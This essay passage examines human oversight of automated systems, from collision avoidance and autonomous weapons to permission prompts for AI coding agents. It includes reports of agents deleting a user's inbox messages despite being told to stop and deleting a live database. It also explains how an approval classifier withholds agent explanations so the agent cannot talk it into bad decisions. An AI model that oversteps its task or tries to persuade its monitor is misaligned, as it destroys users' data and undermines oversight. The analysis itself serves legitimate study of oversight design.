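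A better description might also have helped. The NTSB simulated a system that announces where the traffic is. Its first alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending," came 59 seconds before the collision, which would have given the pilots time to look in the right direction. With only 20 seconds left and a warning that gave no position, a command would probably have been more useful.

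### How ACAS X chooses a command

The newer system in those simulations belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS. Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand over many years and adjusted them as problems appeared. For ACAS X, they specify what can happen and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the commands in advance.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that collision avoidance is hard because sensors locate aircraft only roughly, and pilots and aircraft don't all behave the same way. ACAS X deals with this by treating an encounter as a **Markov decision process**, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken.

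In a simplified version, the state s consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are close horizontally, and any command already on display. The possible actions a include issuing no command, "climb" and "descend". The expected cost of an action is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost, such as the disruption from a command. The second adds up the costs of all possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, assuming the system chooses the lowest-cost action a′ from then on. The computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass, when it is clear whether they have collided. This produces a large table of costs, one for every combination of state and action.

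In flight, the system estimates how likely each state is, averages the table's costs accordingly and picks the cheapest action. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 units and a command costs 10:

| | Wait | Command a climb now |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds left | 0.03% collision risk and 20% chance of a later command: 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.01% collision risk: 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 25 seconds left | 0.5% collision risk and 90% chance of a later command: 50 + 9 = 59 | 0.05% collision risk: 5 + 10 = 15 |

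The system waits at first, then commands a climb. Unlike the formula for deciding when to ask a reviewer, this calculation properly values waiting, because the system can still act a moment later. People still choose the penalties used in the calculation. If engineers raise the penalty for issuing a command, pilots get fewer false alarms but sometimes a later warning.

The computer also needs a model of how pilots respond to alerts. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, says that earlier work assumed pilots always respond in the same way, which can reduce safety when they don't. Their method allows for different responses. If some pilots are likely to react late, for example, it may be better to issue the command earlier.

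The NTSB describes ACAS X's models as based on machine learning, but the table is fixed before take-off, so engineers can test the same table that aircraft will use. The table's size can be a problem for aircraft computers, so researchers have tried replacing the version for unmanned aircraft with a neural network that approximates it. They then have to show that the network doesn't give a dangerous command in any state where the table would have given a safe one.

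General safety studies by the FAA found that, compared with TCAS II, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20% and issues 65% fewer alerts. But no airline was using it when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. In the Washington accident, it would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier but still no command, because it has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS II.

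### Aircraft that carry out the command themselves

If a pilot must obey a command within five seconds, the aircraft could carry it out itself, as some Airbus aircraft do. European regulators first certified the function for the A380 in 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory appears, it flies the climb or descent. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot to fly it themselves. If the autopilot is off, the display shows them how to follow the command.

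This moves the human from carrying out a command to being on the loop. It removes the delay, and it should prevent overreactions and wrong-direction responses as long as the crew leaves the autopilot on. The pilots can still intervene, for instance if an engine fails during the climb. But they have very little time to recognise a bad manoeuvre, so their supervision can't make up for poorly tested software.

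The US Air Force's F-16 goes further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers gave it three rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
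3. Avoid the collision.

Avoiding the collision comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore activates only after a competent pilot would normally have pulled up. By then, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Pilots can also override it.

In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up, which a cockpit warning could not have got an unconscious pilot to do. By 2019, the system's developers credited it with saving at least eight pilots. This count is fairly persuasive because the flight data show how close each aircraft came to the ground, although some of the pilots might have recovered on their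 own.

### What justifies obedience

Urgency alone doesn't justify obeying a machine. A sepsis alarm can also be urgent, but it leaves treatment to a clinician who can examine the patient. TCAS, by contrast, can only tell a pilot to change or maintain her vertical speed, and following a command typically takes her no more than 300 to 500 feet from her assigned altitude. Following an unnecessary command is therefore usually a small disruption, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on both aircraft.

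Engineers also ran millions of computer simulations of TCAS before pilots had to follow it. In a 1982 trial, Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, so observers could compare the commands with real traffic before anyone acted on them. In a second trial, in 1987, Piedmont's pilots could see the commands and follow them. United and Northwest later flew more than 4,500 hours with near-production equipment.

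TCAS still makes mistakes. Safety studies cited by the FAA predicted that it would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS. Pilots must follow its commands despite this risk because they can't reliably identify the few harmful ones in the seconds available, and trying to do so would delay their response to all the others.

Pilots have a separate reason to obey when commands are coordinated, because each command is safe only in combination with the other aircraft's. The F-16's system avoids the ground, so it has no other aircraft to coordinate with. Automatic action is justified there because the pilot has almost no time left and the system intervenes so rarely.

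The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software also had a narrow task, which was to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The pilots could cut power to the motor MCAS used, but they first had to work out what was happening while several other warnings sounded. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and limits how often the software can act.

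Tests also justify mandatory obedience only in the conditions they cover. They support obeying TCAS at cruising altitude, but the balance between failing to prevent collisions and issuing unnecessary commands is different near the ground. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits for ACAS Xa first, and to require them only if they prove safe.

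## Weapons: human judgement before the use of force

Obeying an unnecessary TCAS command usually changes an aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, but firing at an aircraft wrongly identified as hostile can kill its crew. Air-defence crews may still have only a minute to decide whether to fire.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main US policy on how much of a decision to use force a machine may make. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It covers the design, purchase and use of weapons with autonomous functions, except cyber weapons, mines and a few other categories.

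### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets after someone has activated it.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | It varies; after launching a "fire and forget" missile, perhaps nothing |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable |
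| Other autonomous | The weapon | The definition doesn't require any means of intervening |

The semi-autonomous category corresponds roughly to a human in the loop, and the operator-supervised category to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon may still, by itself, find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the target.

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definition doesn't settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether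 they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

The category also depends on how a military uses the weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Feng and colleagues argued that the autonomy of AI agents is likewise a design choice, separate from their capability.

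### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this wording had not changed since 2012 and was central to the American position in United Nations talks. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

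This makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship needs a different kind of supervision from a drone over a town. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the phrase ambiguous, and without a minimum standard, it is hard to say which designs would fail. European tests of human involvement in loan decisions at least check whether the reviewer has the information and authority to change the result.

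The judgement can also come long before a shot. A commander who activates a weapon to attack enemy radars in a certain area for two hours has made a judgement about the use of force, even though the weapon will select each radar. If the weapon can't stay within the time and area she intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop for every engagement.

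### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

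Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that tests under realistic conditions have covered what an enemy might do, that operators can understand the controls, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military later substantially changes the algorithm, targets or operating environment, the weapon needs a new review.

Four uses are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
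- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on them against urgent or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, although an aircraft or vehicle may have people inside. The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people, but they would need the senior approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

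In the review, officials authorise a type of weapon for a type of use, so one decision covers many later engagements. The Australian Cabinet's approval of Robodebt was similarly broad, but the weapons review is better designed because officials must check evidence about how the weapon performs. They still can't know in advance whether a particular aircraft on a particular night will be friendly.

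### Changes since the 2023 revision

In a mid-2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline has passed, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version as of early December.

Other documents suggest that the Pentagon expects to reduce human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the US military revised in April 2026. The guidance describes current systems as ones where a human initiates actions and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This claim concerns current practice, which the department could change without violating the directive.

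The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office responsible for teaching staff about the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but safe use of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on monitoring.

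### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

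The inquiry found several contributing factors:

- The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have used.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.
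- The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery hadn't loaded one of the sets of codes used to recognise friendly aircraft.

The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change. But if the classification had been right, the crew could have been killed while waiting.

By this account, a human was in the loop and the output, "this is an anti-radiation missile", was purely descriptive. But the crew's rules and training made that output sufficient grounds to fire. Their approval added little protection because their main independent evidence, the unanswered query, supported the classification.

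On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write the 2012 directive, reconstructs the incident in *Army of None* (2018). Since the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a possible launch. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If Scharre is right, the standby setting was the last safeguard against firing, and the order removed it without anyone deciding to shoot.

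Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system tracks ten enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly flights, detects every missile, and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, four of its 14 alarms, or 29%, will be about friendly aircraft. A crew that has learned to trust the system because it is "99.99% accurate" would be badly misled.

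The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with better displays, software and training. An approval step alone would not have been enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had one.

### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using software called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza. Their report relied on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The army disputed the account, and no independent investigator has published an examination of the software or its records.

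| | The officers' account | The army's response |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked about 37,000 | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people whom soldiers may attack |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man | Analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition |
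| Errors | About 10%, based on a sample the army had checked | The army doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |

A rating of this kind is a prediction, but a list of people above a cut-off can work as a recommendation to attack them. Under the American definitions, which don't bind Israel, a bomb dropped on a person from the list could still count as semi-autonomous, because an officer had selected the target. The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover Lavender.

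If the officers' account is accurate, the review caught very few of the software's mistakes. Checking for a man's voice would reveal a woman selected by mistake, but not the wrong man. One officer working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 people this way in about 26 days. If 10% of the classifications were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though that isn't the number of people the army attacked.

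Correctly identifying a target isn't enough to make a strike lawful. The laws of war also require an attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The officers said that the army sometimes accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The army said that it assessed each strike individually. If the officers are right, commanders were applying a general allowance for civilian deaths, although the law requires a judgement about each attack.

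### The case for a human decision

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that a human should decide whether to kill someone even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have clearly surrendered, the programmers could say they had warned the military that it might make mistakes. The commander could say she didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for these deaths.

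One reply is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, as she would be for firing inaccurate artillery near a village. This seems right when she understood the risk, but less so if she relied on official tests and the weapon failed in a way nobody foresaw. Ordinary equipment can fail like that too, however.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, so letting it decide treats the victim as an object to be processed. On this view, a human must at least consider whether the particular person targeted should die. This argument supports a stricter rule for weapons that target people, but it doesn't apply to systems that shoot down unmanned missiles.

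Critics doubt that the victim of a hurried airstrike receives any more respect than the victim of an autonomous drone. Heyns's argument gives little support to a 20-second check, because the reviewer hardly considers the person targeted.

### The case for fewer errors

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't feel fear or want revenge, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to protect himself. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

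Suppose human operators wrongly kill 50 civilians in 1,000 strikes and a machine would kill 30. Requiring a human decision would then lead to 20 more civilian deaths, and anyone who defends the requirement on grounds of dignity has to explain why dignity justifies those deaths. The civilians would presumably prefer the lower risk.

But somebody has to know that the figures are 50 and 30. Engineers could test TCAS in millions of simulated encounters because aircraft move in fairly predictable ways and nobody is trying to fool the system. An enemy will disguise targets and change tactics, and armies often don't establish who they killed. A software fault can also cause the same mistake in every copy of a weapon, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary more. Until a military can produce good evidence from realistic conditions, Arkin's argument supports research and testing more than deployment.

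The two aims don't always conflict, since software could check targets that people have chosen and block an attack on a hospital or a friendly aircraft. A human would still have to decide to kill, because the software could only prevent strikes. However, a wrong block could leave soldiers undefended.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Both the responsibility and the dignity arguments assume that the human really decides. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish questions this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a **moral crumple zone**, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

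One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many people then blamed the operators for misreading the situation.

The Patriot crew could easily have been in the same position. They approved the shot, but other people had chosen the classification criteria, the training and the rules for self-defence. The British inquiry prevented this by identifying these as causes.

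Elish's argument also weakens a common answer to Sparrow, which is to put a human in the loop so that someone is responsible. If an officer must approve dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each, her name on the approvals makes it easy to find someone to punish, but she is not responsible in Sparrow's sense. For that, she would need time, independent information and the freedom to refuse. If she doesn't have them, the commanders who set the pace should answer for it.

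### Anthropic and the US military

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised the question of whether a supplier may insist on its own limits on how its product is used. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

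In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the Pentagon.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that a restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. The dissenting judge, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, objected that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

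In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

Anthropic's stated objection is that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This objection is closer to Arkin's standard than to Heyns's, since better evidence of reliability could in principle resolve it. The Pentagon's strongest point is about authorisation, because an elected government is accountable for how it fights and officers need to know their equipment will work. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and a limit stated in advance is easier to plan around than a sudden refusal. Neither court had to decide whether the technology is safe enough for autonomous weapons.

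### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one.

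About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

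The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would go further than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons if senior officials approve them. It would still allow systems that shoot down missiles, where waiting for a human decision can be most dangerous. It might not cover a system like Lavender, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally selected the target. A treaty would also need to require that officers have enough time and information to make that decision.

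## Coding agents: permission prompts and automated approval

Programmers who use AI coding agents may also spend only seconds on each approval, although most of what they approve is harmless. A coding agent, which writes, runs and tests programs on a user's computer, can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Companies and researchers have counted users' answers to these requests, so there is more direct evidence about human approval for coding agents than for weapons or loans.

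### From text to commands

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it that turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test:

1. The program sends the model her request and a list of tools it may use, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).
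2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, for example to run the test.
3. The program checks this against its permission rules. It then runs the command, refuses it, or shows the user a prompt and waits.
4. If the command runs, the program adds the result to the conversation and the model writes its next request.

The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished. Each tool request is a command to a machine, and the permission prompt in step 3 stops the program from running it until the user approves. This puts a human in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. If the user turns prompts off, the model may write the same text, but the program runs the command without waiting for approval.

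The approval check has to be in the program, because an instruction to the model doesn't reliably stop an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Permission prompts are one of three common controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules for it. Limits work only if someone sets them tightly enough. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a development task. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to settings that gave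 the agent write access to live data.

### How often people say yes

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

These rates may be less alarming than they look, because they don't show how carefully people check. The same is true of a loan officer who almost always follows the credit score. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

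Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rule for allowing shell commands, and most of these rules allowed practically any command.

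*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear. A prompt typically shows a command, and even a short, familiar command may run a long script that the user hasn't read.

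### What developers say they check

Developers readily describe their own approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully
- 33.6% skimmed them
- 20.6% approved by default
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.

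One interviewee said that reading and approving every request was exhausting. Another thought that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to divide their attention, provided they can recognize which requests are dangerous.

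Careful code review doesn't make up for approving an agent's actions without close review, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else.

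Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warning developers about the dangers won't be enough, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users may differ in other ways.

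Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without checking closely, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All these answers are self-reports from people who chose to take part, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

### The study of 1,053 testers

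To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

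Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, an AI system that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how their decisions overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
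| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup.

Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

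The formula for when to ask a reviewer shows why this drop matters. The table illustrates this by applying the study's catch rates to the earlier example of an agent that is right 99% of the time and whose mistakes cost $1,000 (with c = $1 and r = 0).

| Reviewer | Catch rate d | Value of asking, (1 − p)dL − c |
|---|---|---|
| All testers | 0.136 | 0.01 × 0.136 × $1,000 − $1 = $0.36 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.01 × 0.05 × $1,000 − $1 = −$0.50 |

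The same prompt goes from slightly useful to worse than useless as the reviewer tires. But this depends heavily on the size of the potential loss. If a mistake costs $100,000, even the tired reviewer is worth $49 per prompt. Reviewing changes to a live database can therefore be worthwhile even when the catch rate is low. It would be better to remove prompts for trivial actions than to remove that review, because the reviewer would then be less tired when an important action comes up.

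### How far the result carries over

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing by approving a deletion. A developer whose own work is at stake may check more carefully, or less carefully because she is more absorbed in the task, so the error could go in either direction.

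The comparison of early and late prompts is weaker than the main result because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster or more careless from the start. In that case, fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

Catch rates can be much higher in another setting. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, involving tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Based on the published figures, the group that approved every action individually blocked about 60% of these seven, compared with about 54% for the group that relied on review by a model and about 40% for the group that set standing rules in advance.

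People refused about 60% of bad actions in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants had practised on examples and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary coding. Yan's model reviewer did no better than the people, so automated review doesn't always have a high catch rate. However, that reviewer was different from Claude Code's classifier and judged different actions, so its results provide little evidence of how well the classifier works.

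Evidence from real projects suggests fatigue or something like it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The size of the changes didn't fall, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined. The time reviewers took to complete a review also rose sharply. They may have learned, correctly, that the agents were usually right, but that doesn't obviously explain why they became slower.

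### Approving a plan or each step

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

Part of this gap reflects users' preferences rather than their attention. A user may reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. Still, users who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them. A plan comes before the work, describes it in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, which she already knows.

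Developers' reasons for interrupting an agent fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command. Developers can spot a misunderstanding in a plan before any damage occurs, whereas a prompt to approve one command shows them little of the rest of the work.

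But a plan leaves out details that determine how much harm an action does. "Remove unused files" may be a reasonable step in a plan, but the agent might delete the only copy of a customer list. The agent also finds information during the work that changes what it does next. Developers seem to want checks at particular moments as well as at the start: 65% wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

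Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. A user who refuses to let the agent delete a folder may mean "not that folder" or "don't solve this by deleting things", and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. If she approves nearly everything, it stops asking about low-risk plans, but changes to security-sensitive files still require her approval. Its designers tested it on simulated developers, who don't get tired. Real developers do, and the system could count approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to get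 rid of prompts.

### The three tiers of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions such as a configuration for American health data.

The program sorts each action into one of three tiers:

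1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so the program allows them. It also follows narrow rules the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter. It sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** The program allows these without further checks, because developers normally keep a history of project files and can review or undo the changes.
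3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

The first two tiers depend on the type of action, and the second relies on the action being reversible. A model judges individual cases only in the third tier, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second pass reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also found that the classifier was worse at spotting overreach when given both the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Human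 reviewers had a similar problem with explanations in several of the experiments described earlier.

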